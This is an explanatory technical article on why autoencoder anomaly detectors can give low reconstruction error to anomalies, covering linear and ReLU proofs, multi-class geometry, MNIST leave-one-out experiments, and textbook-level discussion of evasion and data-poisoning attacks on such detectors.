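# When autoencoder anomaly detectors reconstruct anomalies well: natural failures and crafted inputs

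## How an autoencoder detects anomalies and how its score can be too low

Anomaly detection is the task of finding inputs that do not fit the pattern of ordinary data, such as a cracked part on a production line, an intruder's traffic on an office network or a tumour on a scan. Ordinary examples are usually plentiful, but anomalies are rare, and the next one may be unlike any seen before. Engineers therefore often train a model on ordinary ("normal") data alone and flag inputs that fit it badly. One of the most popular models for this is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) lists industrial inspection, medical imaging, video surveillance and network intrusion detection among the autoencoder's uses. In particle physics, *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection*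 (CMS Collaboration, 2025) reports that the CMS experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider runs two autoencoder-based anomaly detectors in the electronics that decide, in real time, which collisions to record.

An autoencoder trained only on normal data should reconstruct normal inputs well and other inputs badly, so a large difference between an input and its reconstruction marks an anomaly. The method misses anomalies that the network reconstructs well. This sometimes happens without an attack, because the network can reconstruct more kinds of input than its designers intended, but an attacker can also manipulate the input or the training data to cause it.

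### The detection recipe

An autoencoder consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an input, a list of numbers such as pixel values or sensor readings, into a shorter list called the code. The decoder turns the code back into a list as long as the original. The layers usually narrow towards the middle of the network and then widen. The narrowest layer is the bottleneck, its width is the latent dimension, and the space of all possible codes is the latent space.

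The width of the middle layer strongly affects how well an autoencoder rebuilds its input. Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, trained several networks on MNIST, a public collection of 70,000 handwritten digits, each an image of 784 pixels. With 16 units in the middle layer the rebuilt digits were legible, and with 64 they were much better. With 8, a 4 came back as a 9 and a 2 came back as something like a 3. A network whose bottleneck is too narrow therefore rebuilds even normal inputs badly. With no bottleneck or other constraint, the network can come close to the identity mapping, which copies any input to the output, and it then rebuilds anomalies as accurately as normal inputs.

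The anomaly score is the reconstruction error. For an input of n numbers, subtract each rebuilt number from the original, square the differences and average them:

error(x) = (1/n) × [(x₁ − x̂₁)² + … + (xₙ − x̂ₙ)²]

where x̂ is the rebuilt version of x. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the average of this error over the training data as small as possible. The engineer then fixes a threshold, and the detector flags any new input whose error exceeds it. A common way to choose the threshold is to score a batch of normal inputs and take a high percentile of the results. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, a benchmark for fault detection in simulated control tasks, set the thresholds of most of their detectors this way. At the 99th percentile, about one normal input in a hundred will set off the alarm.

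A false alarm occurs when a normal input's error exceeds the threshold, and a missed anomaly occurs when an anomaly's error stays below it. Lowering the threshold reduces missed anomalies but increases false alarms, and the right balance depends on the application. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020) gives medical diagnosis and fraud detection as cases where misses are the more serious mistake, and monitoring of large data streams as a case where false alarms are.

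To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUC, the area under the curve that plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal inputs flagged, over all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal input, so a perfect ranking gives 1 and a score with no information gives 0.5. A high AUC can make a detector look better than it is. An AUC of 1 shows only that some threshold separates the anomalies from the normal inputs. *F1-EV Score* (2023) illustrates this with three toy detectors that all reach 1, although one leaves only a tiny gap between normal and anomalous scores. *Is AUC the best measure for practical comparison of anomaly detectors?* (2023) argues that because anomalies are scarce, the region of low false-alarm rates is usually the one that matters. If a factory checks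 10,000 parts a day and 10 are defective, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent produces about 100 false alarms a day, compared with at most 10 correct ones.

### What training enforces and what it leaves open

This method can work very well. Michelucci trained a network with a 64-unit bottleneck on the 60,000 training digits of MNIST, then added one picture of a shoe, from a separate collection of clothing images, to the 10,000 test digits. Of the 10,001 images, the shoe had the largest reconstruction error, 0.062. The next largest, 0.022, came from a malformed digit that could be a 4 or an unfinished 9. Any threshold between those two values flags only the shoe. However, this result comes from one shoe and one trained network, and Michelucci warns that such detectors are unstable because another architecture may give different errors and therefore different outliers. He suggests training several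 models and averaging their scores.

The premise at work here has two halves. Training lowers the error on normal data, and the error stays high everywhere else. The training loss enforces only the first. It is an average over training examples, so every adjustment of the weights serves to lower the error on those examples, and no term in it raises the error on anything. Yoon, Noh and Park (2021), in *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, contrast this with a probability model, whose total probability must come to 1. Giving more probability to the training data there means taking it away from other inputs. An autoencoder has no such budget. (The budget is not a cure in itself. As the CMS Collaboration notes, normalizing flows, a family of models that do assign proper probabilities, can also rate outliers as highly likely.)

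The error often stays high away from the normal data, mainly because of the bottleneck. A decoder that takes 64 numbers as input can produce only a 64-dimensional surface of outputs in the 784-dimensional space of images. Any input far from that surface must have a large error, whatever the weights, and most possible images are far from it. But training only fits the surface to the normal data and doesn't control where it goes beyond that data, so an anomaly near one of those outer parts gets a low score.

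Yoon and colleagues call this failure outlier reconstruction and define it as occurring when an input x* has little or no probability under the normal data distribution but a reconstruction error below the threshold. The CMS Collaboration describes it as an overlap between the region where the network's error is low and the region where anomalies occur. Nothing in training prevents the two regions from overlapping outside the normal data, and the detector misses anomalies where they do. One well-known case is complexity bias, in which the network reconstructs outliers easily because they are simpler than the training data.

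Detecting some anomalies well is therefore no evidence that an autoencoder will detect others. Mittag and colleagues compared eight detectors on a program landing a simulated spacecraft. Across nine kinds of injected fault, the autoencoder ranked fifth with a mean AUC of 0.705, while the best detector reached 0.874. The test covered one environment with 20 runs per fault, so the ranking may not carry over to others. Mittag and colleagues say the autoencoder's main limitation is that it reconstructs some abnormal inputs too well.

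### A detector with two sensors

A minimal example uses two thermometers on the same pipe, with readings scaled so that normal operation covers the range from −2 to 2. When the pipe works, the thermometers nearly agree, so normal readings (x₁, x₂) lie close to the line x₁ = x₂. The autoencoder has a latent dimension of 1 and has learned to encode the two readings as their average, which the decoder outputs twice. This projects every pair of readings onto the line, so the error is ((x₁ − x₂)/2)². With the threshold at 0.05, the detector accepts readings that differ by up to about 0.45.

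| Reading | Rebuilt as | Error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.0, 1.2), normal | (1.1, 1.1) | 0.01 | passes, rightly |
| (1, −1), blocked pipe | (0, 0) | 1 | flagged, rightly |
| (100, 100), fire | (100, 100) | 0 | passes, wrongly |
| (−1, −1), blocked pipe with falsified first sensor | (−1, −1) | 0 | passes, wrongly |

The fire is a natural outlier reconstruction because nobody tampered with the readings. A temperature fifty times beyond the normal range pushed both thermometers up together, along the line on which the network makes no error, so the fire scores lower than the healthy reading (1.0, 1.2). This can also happen in more than two dimensions. Bouman and Heskes prove that linear autoencoders can have zero error on points arbitrarily far from the data. The example also shows that an average can hide which anomalies a detector misses. Among the normal reading (1.0, 1.2) and the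 two untampered anomalies, the blocked pipe scores higher than the normal reading and the fire scores lower. The AUC is therefore 0.5, the value for pure guessing, even though the detector always catches blocked pipes.

The last row is an evasion attack, in which someone changes an anomalous input so that its score falls below the threshold, without changing the detector. The pipe is still blocked and the true reading is (1, −1), but the attacker controls the first sensor and makes it report −1. Bouman and Heskes point out that attackers can exploit the same low-error regions that cause natural misses. The two anomalies that wrongly pass in the table need different fixes, though. The reading (100, 100) is far from all normal data, so a better-trained detector could catch it. One proposal is the normalized autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues, whose training also raises the error on inputs that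 the network rebuilds well but that are not in the data. The falsified reading (−1, −1) is in the middle of the normal range, so no score computed from those two numbers alone can distinguish it from a healthy pipe's reading. Catching it would take other information, such as a third sensor or the first sensor's recent history.

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes evasion from data poisoning by timing. Evasion alters the inputs of a deployed model, while data poisoning inserts or modifies examples in the training set. In the pipe example, an attacker with access to the training log adds readings like (1, −1), labelled as ordinary operation. A network that can draw only a straight line fits them poorly, but one with more layers can learn a curve that follows the normal readings and then bends round to (1, −1). A blocked pipe then scores near zero with no falsified sensor. Even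 if the line doesn't change, the threshold may rise. If such readings make up 2 percent of the log, the 99th percentile of the training errors is the error of the poisoned readings, and a blocked pipe no longer exceeds the threshold.

The same damage can happen by accident. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* mentions a machine that has already begun to degrade, unnoticed, while engineers collect the "normal" data. Michelucci allows training on a mixed dataset only if outliers are assumed to be a negligible part of it, an assumption that a poisoner deliberately violates. He gives card fraud, at about 0.1 percent of transactions, as a case where the assumption holds.

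### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can touch

Attackers differ in how much they know about the detector. NIST's definition of a white-box attacker covers knowledge of the training data, the architecture and the training settings, but for an autoencoder the attacker mainly needs the weights and the threshold. An attacker who knows the pipe detector's formula can calculate that setting the first sensor to −0.56 is enough to bring the error below the threshold, to 0.048. For a large network, the attacker can use the gradient to find the direction in which small input changes lower the error fastest, then change the input step by step in that direction.

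A black-box attacker has little or no such knowledge and may only be able to submit inputs and watch the response. That is enough to get past the pipe detector. If the attacker lowers the first sensor's reading from 1 in steps of 0.5, the errors are 1, 0.56, 0.25, 0.06 and 0, so the fifth attempt passes. The first four attempts each raise an alarm, which an attacker can tolerate on a private copy of the detector but probably not in a running plant. NIST calls attacks between these two extremes gray-box, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. It considers white-box studies useful mainly as worst-case tests and black-box attacks the most practical.

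Attackers also differ in what they can change. In a feature-space attack, the attacker alters the numbers that the detector reads. In a problem-space attack, the attacker must alter the real object from which software or instruments compute those numbers. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019), which studies malicious Android apps, formalizes the link as a feature mapping, a function that takes an object to its list of numbers. This function usually cannot be run backwards, so an attacker may work out an ideal list of numbers and find that no working app, or no obvious one, produces it. The altered object must also still do what the attacker wants, look plausible to a human inspector, survive ordinary filtering, and be reachable with the changes the attacker is able to make. The gap between the two kinds of attack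 is small for images, because the pixels are the numbers, but wide for network traffic. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), a problem-space attacker has to modify actual packets, and the resulting packets may not produce numbers close to those the attacker was aiming for.

Changing a real object tends to change measurements that the attacker meant to leave alone, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. In the pipe example, suppose the attacker cannot rewrite the first sensor's signal and has to chill the thermometer with a cold pack, and a quarter of the cooling travels down the pipe to the second thermometer. Chilling the first by 2 units, which was enough without this leak, now gives (−1, −1.5), with an error of 0.0625, and sets off the alarm. An attacker who allows for the leak can chill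 the first thermometer by 2.7 units, which gives roughly (−1.7, −1.7) and avoids the alarm.

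## Why linear and simple nonlinear autoencoders reconstruct points far from their data

The two-thermometer detector missed the fire because both readings rose together, along the line that the network reproduces exactly. Every fully trained linear autoencoder has a flat, unbounded region like that line where its reconstruction error is zero. Bourlard and Kamp worked out the underlying mathematics in *Auto-Association by Multilayer Perceptrons and Singular Value Decomposition* (2000, a reprint of their 1988 journal article), and Bouman and Heskes used it in a proof about anomaly detection.

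### The proof for linear networks

The proof starts with principal component analysis (PCA), an older way to compress data without a neural network. PCA finds the directions along which the data vary most, keeps the first d of them, and describes each input by its d coordinates along those directions. Subtract the mean from the data and write each input x as a row of n numbers. Let V be the matrix with n rows and d columns whose columns are the kept directions. The columns have length 1 and stand at right angles to each other, so VᵀV = I, the d-by-d identity matrix. PCA encodes x as xV and decodes the result by multiplying it by Vᵀ:

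x̂ = x V Vᵀ

The reconstruction x̂ is the point nearest to x in the flat subspace that the d directions span, so the error of x is its squared distance from that subspace, divided by n.

Now take any list c of d numbers and form the point a = cVᵀ. Every point of the subspace has this form. Its reconstruction is

a V Vᵀ = c (VᵀV) Vᵀ = c Vᵀ = a

so its error is exactly zero, whatever c is.

The point a can also be far from all the data. Suppose the training point furthest from the mean lies at distance R. Because the columns of V are orthonormal, choosing c with length R + δ puts a at distance R + δ from the mean, and therefore at least δ from every training point. The reconstruction error is zero however large δ is. Bouman and Heskes reach the same conclusion by starting at the edge of the projected data and moving outwards within the subspace.

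A linear autoencoder has two weight matrices, W_enc and W_dec, in place of V and Vᵀ. Extra linear layers add nothing, since a product of matrices is just another matrix. Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that the best such network finds the same subspace as PCA, which means that W_enc = VC and W_dec = C⁻¹Vᵀ for some invertible matrix C. The matrix C only rescales or mixes the numbers in the code, for instance when the encoder doubles them and the decoder halves them again. It cancels in the reconstruction:

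x̂ = x V C C⁻¹ Vᵀ = x V Vᵀ

The PCA proof then applies unchanged. Most networks also add a constant, called a bias, in each layer. Bouman and Heskes show that the best biases subtract the data's mean before encoding and add it back after decoding, so the subspace of zero error passes through the mean instead of the origin.

The proof assumes that training has reached the best possible weights. For linear autoencoders this is a mild assumption, because Baldi and Hornik also showed that they have no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck. If training stops slightly early, the detector can still miss anomalies far from the data, but only up to a finite distance. Suppose the two-thermometer network reconstructs (r, r) as (0.99r, 0.99r). The error is then (0.01r)², which is 1 at (100, 100), so the detector, with its threshold at 0.05, flags the fire. It still accepts equal readings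 up to about 22, eleven times the top of the normal range.

*Autoencoders reloaded* restates the 1988 result that an autoencoder with one hidden layer can at best match PCA, even when the hidden units are nonlinear. The output layer combines the hidden units linearly, so every output lies in a flat subspace, and PCA already finds the best one. The nonlinearity can still limit how far the blind region extends. Sigmoid units, a common choice, only take values between 0 and 1, so the decoder's outputs stay within a bounded part of the subspace, and inputs far enough from that part must have a large error.

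### ReLU networks beyond the edge of the data

Most modern networks instead use the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the whole network computes one linear function plus a constant. Along any straight line leading away from the data, units switch only finitely many times, so the network computes a single such function beyond the last switch. Bouman and Heskes argue that the last switch happens around the edge of the data, where only a few units are active.

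They offer this as an intuition, which is weaker than the proof for linear networks. A ReLU network always becomes linear eventually in every direction, but the last unit may switch on or off well beyond the data. A linear function also need not copy its input. For the ReLU network to share the linear network's fault, its outermost linear piece must reproduce the points on it, and training encourages this only if some of the normal data lie on that piece.

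An autoencoder with a single ReLU unit meets both conditions. Let m be the average of the two thermometer readings, with normal values from −2 to 2. The encoder computes ReLU(m + 2), and the decoder subtracts 2 and outputs the result twice. The unit is on for all normal readings, so the network treats them exactly as the linear one does. A fire that produces readings of (100, 100) gets the code 102 and is reconstructed as (100, 100), with zero error. A frozen pipe at (−100, −100) switches the unit off, so the code is 0, the decoder returns (−2, −2), and the mean squared error is 9,604. The detector therefore misses any overheating that affects both sensors equally, but catches extreme cold that does the same. Bouman and Heskes prove a general version of this result for normal data on the diagonal. If the bias keeps the unit on for every normal point, the network reproduces (c, c) exactly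 for arbitrarily large c.

Bouman and Heskes then trained small networks on two-dimensional data, so that a contour map could show the error across the whole plane. Each data set had 100 points per cluster or 100 points along a noisy curve. The standard network had layers of 2, 5, 1, 5 and 2 units, with a linear output layer. On the maps, they coloured areas with an error below 0.1, which they considered nearly perfectly reconstructed.

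| Normal data | Hidden units | Low error away from the data |
|---|---|---|
| One cluster | ReLU | An area well outside the data; low but less exact in the opposite direction |
| Two clusters | ReLU | An area between the clusters |
| Points along the curve x₂ = x₁² | ReLU, in the standard network and one with layers 2-100-20-1-20-100-2 | Larger areas than for one cluster, continuing in straight lines |
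| One cluster | Sigmoid | None beyond the outermost points along the main direction |
| Two clusters | Sigmoid | A strip between the clusters, at right angles to the line joining them |

In the one-cluster ReLU network, the error in the far-off area was lower than in much of the region that the normal data occupy, so any threshold that flagged points in that area would also flag many normal ones. The lopsided pattern resembles the one-unit example, in which the network copies in one direction but not the other. The larger network trained on the curve had the same fault despite its extra layers and units.

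The sigmoid network handled one cluster well, as its bounded outputs would suggest, but did worse with two. One set of sigmoid units covers each cluster, and where the two sets overlap, their mixture reconstructs a whole strip of points fairly well. No point in the strip had a lower error than every normal point, but a substantial part of the strip had lower errors than many normal points. A threshold at a high percentile of the normal errors would classify all of that part as normal. For the ReLU network, Bouman and Heskes suspect that the units responsible for the gap were still close to their random starting values. More generally, both networks have one unit in the bottleneck, so a continuous decoder can output only a single unbroken curve. To reconstruct two clusters, that curve has to cross the space between them, and anomalies near the crossing may have low errors.

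Bouman and Heskes attribute the difference between the two activation functions to smoothness, arguing that functions with a kink, such as the ReLU, extrapolate worst and smooth ones, such as the sigmoid, do better. Boundedness is a more convincing explanation. The softplus function is a smooth version of the ReLU that approaches a straight line for large inputs, so a softplus network should extrapolate about as badly as a ReLU network. Sigmoid units have become rare in deep networks, however, because the training signal shrinks as it passes back through many layers of them.

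These experiments show that the fault occurs in ordinary training runs, but they include too few contour maps to show how often. Bouman and Heskes therefore recommend checking each trained network for low-error points outside the data. In two dimensions, a grid of test points is enough. For a larger bottleneck, they suggest sampling points from the latent space, decoding them, and then adjusting the decoded points step by step to lower their error. A white-box attacker would do the same calculation.

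### Meet, union and join

The gap between the clusters suggests that the problem is harder when there are several kinds of normal data. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) describes the geometry of this case. It builds on postulates about what neural networks compute from *Axiomatizing Neural Networks via Pursuit of Subspaces* (Yamaç, Duman and colleagues, May 2026). One postulate is that an ideal network returns the point nearest to its input among all the points it can output, a set Yamaç and colleagues call the network's range.

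Suppose each kind of normal data lies on its own flat subspace. (For curved data, the subspaces are flat approximations that hold near a given point.) Three sets matter:

- The meet contains the points that lie on all the subspaces at once.
- The union contains the points that lie on at least one of them.
- The join is the smallest flat subspace that contains them all, so it includes every sum of points from different subspaces.

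The meet is contained in the union, which is contained in the join. Enlarging a set never increases its distance from a point, so every input is at least as close to the join as to the union, and at least as close to the union as to the meet.

In this example, two normal classes lie in three-dimensional space, one along the x axis and the other along the y axis, both with values between −5 and 5. The meet is the origin, the union is the cross formed by the two axes, and the join is the plane z = 0. The table gives the mean squared error on four inputs for three networks, each of which maps an input to the nearest point in one of these sets.

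| Input | Range is the plane (join) | Range is the cross (union) | Range is the origin (meet) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0, 0), normal | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| (3, 3, 0), anomaly | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| (0, 0, 3), anomaly | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| (300, 0, 0), anomaly | 0 | 0 | 30,000 |

A linear autoencoder with a two-unit bottleneck learns the xy-plane, because the normal data vary only along x and y. It reconstructs (x, y, z) as (x, y, 0). It therefore detects (0, 0, 3), which lies outside the plane, but reproduces (3, 3, 0) perfectly, although no normal point has both x and y away from zero. Yamaç and colleagues call this failure join blindness. If all the anomalies lie in this plane, they get the same anomaly score of zero as the normal data, and the AUC is 0.5.

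Training cannot remove join blindness, the failure to detect mixtures of known classes, from a linear network. Adding two possible outputs of a linear decoder always gives another possible output. For example, if one code produces (3, 0, 0) and another produces (0, 3, 0), the sum of the two codes produces (3, 3, 0). A linear network that reconstructs both classes must therefore reconstruct every mixture of them.

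A nonlinear network can avoid the mixtures. One with ReLU units can compute

x̂ = ReLU(x − |y|) − ReLU(−x − |y|)

and the same formula with x and y exchanged for ŷ, and set ẑ to 0. (The absolute value |y| is itself a sum of two ReLU units.) This network reproduces every point on either axis exactly and returns (0, 0, 0) for (3, 3, 0), with an error of 6. The nearest point on the cross would have given an error of 3, as in the table. In general, a network's error is never smaller than the mean squared distance to its range, and the two are equal only when the network returns the nearest point. Yamaç and colleagues note that ordinary autoencoders need not do so, and their statements about scores depend on the postulate that they do.

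The ReLU formula still reproduces (300, 0, 0) because the x axis, as a subspace, extends without limit. Yamaç and colleagues attribute both faults that Bouman and Heskes describe, low error between clusters and low error far outside them, to a range that is too broad. But their union of subspaces excludes only wrong combinations of values. It includes extreme values along a normal direction, so even a network that learned the union perfectly would not flag the fire in the two-thermometer example.

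Yamaç and colleagues tested the geometry on toy data of the same form, with normal points on two lines that span a plane. A linear network with a two-unit bottleneck had an average error of 0.143 on unseen normal points and 0.136 on anomalies, for an AUC of 0.456. A ReLU network of the same width had a larger average error on normal points, 0.244, but its average error on anomalies was 1.624, for an AUC of 1.

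A ReLU network may still learn the plane, because the plane and the cross both reproduce the normal data with zero error. Yamaç and colleagues therefore add a loss term that uses perturbed normal points. It penalizes the network if the reconstruction is far from the original point (the "pull") and also if it is too close to the perturbed one (the "push"). For example, if the normal point (3, 0, 0) is perturbed to (3, 1, 0), a network that has learned the plane returns (3, 1, 0). With a push margin equal to the size of the perturbation, the penalty is 1 for each part, 2 in total. A network that returns the nearest point on the cross, (3, 0, 0), has no penalty.

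The method works only for the kinds of deviation that the perturbations cover. If the perturbed version were (3, 0, 1), the plane network would return (3, 0, 0), incur no penalty and still fail to detect (3, 3, 0). On a small table of heart-rhythm records, the added term gave an average F1 score of 67.7 percent, against 60.0 for the best earlier method in the comparison. F1 combines the share of anomalies caught with the share of alarms that are correct. But the validation set that Yamaç and colleagues used to pick the final version of each network contained anomalies, so the result is weaker evidence for settings where only normal data are available.

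Anomalies with low reconstruction error can also be detected from their codes. In the plane network, (3, 3, 0) has the code (3, 3) and (300, 0, 0) has the code (300, 0), while all normal codes lie on the two axes between −5 and 5. Bouman and Heskes list several earlier detectors that score the code as well as the error. A score based on distance from the centre would flag (300, 0) but not (3, 3), which is closer to the centre than the normal code (5, 0). A score based on the density of normal codes would flag both. Bouman and Heskes doubt that code-based scores are reliable for nonlinear networks, because their experiments produced low-error anomalies whose codes were close to normal ones.

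### What happens with too little capacity

Narrowing the bottleneck to shrink the blind region causes errors on the normal data. With one unit, the linear network in the example can output only points on a line. If the two classes have the same spread, every line through the origin in the plane fits the training data equally well, and training may settle on the diagonal x = y. The normal point (3, 0, 0) is then reconstructed as (1.5, 1.5, 0), with an error of 1.5, while the anomaly (3, 3, 0) still has an error of zero. This ranking is worse than with two units, which gave the two points equal scores. In the toy test by Yamaç and colleagues, a one-unit linear network had large errors on both normal points (1.386) and anomalies (1.435), and an AUC of 0.422.

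When the classes share a direction, a narrow network tends to keep the shared part and lose what distinguishes them, which Yamaç and colleagues call meet preference. Suppose one class varies along x and z and the other along y and z, with a variance of 1 in each direction. Over the combined data, z has a variance of 1, but x and y have variances of only 1/2 because each varies in half of the data. A one-unit linear network therefore keeps z and reconstructs the normal point (3, 0, 1) as (0, 0, 1), with an error of 3, which may raise a false alarm.

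With M equally common classes, a linear network keeps the shared directions first whenever

σ²(shared) > σ²(own) / M

where σ² is the variance within a class. With ten classes, a direction specific to one class needs more than ten times the variance of the shared one to take priority. The proof assumes that the class-specific directions are at right angles to each other, and it concerns linear networks at their optimum. It establishes that normal points will have larger errors, but not what the AUC will be, which depends on where the anomalies are.

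A linear network may have no good width. In the example with two axes, a network with one unit fails to reproduce the normal data, one with two units cannot detect any anomaly in the plane, and one with three units can copy any input.

### A theorem that autoencoders do detect unseen anomalies

A theorem by Chen and Liu (ICLR 2026) appears to contradict this. In *Two-Layer Convolutional Autoencoders Trained on Normal Data Provably Detect Unseen Anomalies*, they analyse how such a network changes during training and prove that a gap opens between its error on normal data and on anomalies.

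The theorem applies to a two-layer convolutional network, which slides small filters, called kernels, across the input and responds where the input matches them. The training data are all normal, and the analysis treats inputs as made up of features, the patterns that a kernel can match. Chen and Liu associate each feature with a set of directions, called its cone set. They prove that during training the cone sets of the normal features "absorb" the kernels, so that the kernels end up pointing more nearly along normal features than along others. Because the network uses these kernels to rebuild every input, it rebuilds normal features better than unfamiliar ones. Experiments on synthetic data support the theorem, and Chen and Liu also trace how the kernels move in a network trained on real data.

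This mechanism depends on the anomaly containing a feature that the normal data lack. In the three-dimensional example, the normal features correspond to the x and y directions. Kernels aligned with x and y do not respond to (0, 0, 3), so the network reconstructs it badly. They do respond to both components of (3, 3, 0), which combines familiar features in an unfamiliar way, and to (300, 0, 0), which is a familiar feature at an extreme strength. The theorem explains why autoencoders detect the first anomaly but gives no reason to expect them to detect the other two.

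The linear proof is consistent with Chen and Liu's theorem. A linear autoencoder's error is the input's squared distance from its subspace, divided by n, so the error is large for any input far outside the subspace and zero for any input inside it. Bouman and Heskes prove that some anomalies go undetected, but a large class of others can still be caught. The two results would conflict only if Chen and Liu's theorem covered every possible anomaly, and an explanation based on the alignment of kernels with features cannot do that.

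Many real anomalies mix both types. The input (3, 3, 0.5) combines familiar features in a new way and adds a small amount of an unfamiliar one. The new combination adds nothing to the plane network's error, which comes only from the last coordinate and is 0.5²/3, or about 0.083. Whether the detector flags this input depends on the threshold, which in turn depends on how noisy the normal data are.

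## Image autoencoders that reconstruct digits they never saw

Handwritten digits are made from a small set of strokes, so many of them are mixtures of features found in other digits. Yoon and colleagues point out that a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9. A network trained without 9s may therefore still reconstruct them well. MNIST has become the usual dataset for testing for this failure and comparing remedies.

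### Familiar parts in unfamiliar images

Yoon and colleagues trained a convolutional autoencoder on all ten MNIST digits and then tested it on other kinds of images. The network reconstructed an all-black image, pieces of digits, and characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten letters from many alphabets. It could not reconstruct a picture of a shirt, so it had not learned the identity mapping. Early work on autoencoders concentrated on preventing that mapping, but this network missed obvious outliers even without learning it.

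The table gives the AUC for several kinds of outlier, with MNIST test digits as the normal images. Yoon and colleagues made the half digits by blacking out the top or bottom half of a test digit, and the chimeras by joining the top of one digit to the bottom of a different one. The last column is for the normalized autoencoder, their proposed remedy, which has the same architecture.

| Outliers | Plain autoencoder | Normalized autoencoder |
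|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uniform grey images | 0.934 | 1.00 |
| Omniglot characters | 0.885 | 0.995 |
| Chimeras | 0.761 | 0.992 |
| Half digits | 0.523 | 0.999 |

Both networks also detected clothing images almost perfectly. The plain network did worst on the images made from pieces of real digits, and its score for half digits was close to guessing. No weighted average of whole digits produces a half digit, so the gap between clusters that caused trouble in two dimensions cannot explain this result. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the network learns to rebuild each part of an image separately and cannot detect whether the parts belong together. That ability is useful in most applications of neural networks, but it lets an anomaly detector reconstruct anomalies well and therefore miss them.

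### Leaving one digit out

For a harder test, Yoon and colleagues trained on nine digits, treated the tenth as the anomaly, and repeated this for every digit.

| Digit left out | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.819 | 0.131 | 0.843 | 0.734 | 0.661 | 0.755 | 0.844 | 0.542 | 0.902 | 0.537 | 0.677 |
| Normalized | 0.989 | 0.919 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.978 | 0.938 | 0.975 | 0.929 | 0.934 | 0.955 |

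The plain network did little better than guessing on 7 and 9 and much worse than guessing on 1, where flagging the smallest errors would have worked far better. Yoon and colleagues attribute the weak results on 1, 4, 7 and 9 to the network recombining strokes from other digits. Complexity bias probably contributes to the result for 1, because a single stroke leaves few pixels to get wrong. Some models that assign proper probabilities did even worse. Glow, a normalizing flow, had an AUC of 0.014 on 1 and a mean AUC of 0.505.

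The comparison somewhat exaggerates the advantage of the normalized network, because the plain network's result depends heavily on its bottleneck. Yoon and colleagues chose the latent dimension of each method by its AUC on uniform grey images, which are a poor guide to handwriting. In a separate, shorter experiment they left out the 9 and varied the latent dimension:

| Latent dimension | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
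|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.626 | 0.748 | 0.825 | 0.614 | 0.525 | 0.506 | 0.546 | 0.556 |
| Normalized | 0.591 | 0.550 | 0.723 | 0.911 | 0.926 | 0.884 | 0.830 | 0.732 |

With the right width, the plain network reaches 0.825 instead of 0.537. The normalized network has a higher peak and beats 0.825 at every tested width from 16 to 128, but it does worse than the plain one at widths of 8 and below. An engineer without examples of the digit 9 cannot tune the width this way, so the normalized network's wider range of good widths may matter more in practice than its higher peak.

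### Searching a two-unit latent space for blind spots

Bouman and Heskes tested whether a narrow enough bottleneck avoids the problem, as the table might suggest, using a convolutional autoencoder that compressed each digit to only two numbers. They chose this size to rule out the identity mapping as a cause, and it also let them map the whole latent space. They decoded each point on a grid over that space into an image, ran the image through the autoencoder, and recorded its reconstruction error.

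With 4, 5 and 7 as the normal digits, the codes for 4 and 5 formed separate groups with 7 between them. The map showed a region of very low error well outside all three groups, around (−4.2, −5.2). The image decoded from there shared some features with the training digits but looked like none of them. Its error was 0.014, while the smallest error on any normal digit was 8.47.

A second network, trained on 0 and 1, had a small low-error region where the codes of the two digits meet. The image decoded from (0.535, −0.353) mixed a 0 with a 1 and had an error of 0.022, while the smallest error on normal data was 1.61. Another low-error region lay at the edge of the 1s, where there were few training digits. Images decoded from there were strongly slanted 1s, which a user would probably want the detector to accept, so low error outside the training data is not always a fault.

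Bouman and Heskes define the error as a mean over an input's values, but some of these errors are too large to be means. The pixels and the network's outputs both lie between 0 and 1, so a mean squared error cannot exceed 1. Bouman and Heskes do not say what scale 8.47 and 1.61 are on. Most likely, the figures are sums over the 784 pixels, which would make the smallest normal errors about 0.011 and 0.002 per pixel.

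The comparison holds only if the errors of the decoded images are also sums. If they were averages, 0.014 per pixel would be larger than 0.011 and the comparison would reverse. The maps suggest that they are sums. Bouman and Heskes mark only errors below 0.1 as nearly perfect, and they describe the marked region between the classes as very small for the network trained on 0 and 1. On a per-pixel scale, the marked regions would cover most of the map, because even an all-black output has an average error of about 0.1 per pixel on a typical MNIST digit. If all four figures are sums, the first anomaly's error is about 600 times smaller than that of the best-reconstructed normal digit, and the second's is about 70 times smaller.

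Those ratios overstate the danger because the decoder generated the anomalies. Every image it produces lies on the two-dimensional surface of its possible outputs. A real digit contains details that two numbers cannot encode, so it has a sizeable error even when the network works well. The decoded image of an ordinary 4 would probably also score far below 8.47. A scanner or camera would almost never produce an image exactly on that surface.

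The detector can also miss images that the decoder cannot output exactly. If an image differs from the first decoded anomaly only in seven pixels switched from black to white, and the encoder gives both the same code, its summed error is about 7. That is still below the error of every normal digit, and a threshold at a high percentile of the normal errors would leave even more room. An attacker can construct such an image, but real handwriting gives better evidence about natural inputs. Yamaç and colleagues rebuilt the network for 4, 5 and 7 and tested it on the other seven digits, getting an AUC of 0.866. The network ranked most real anomalies correctly but still confused a substantial number with normal digits.

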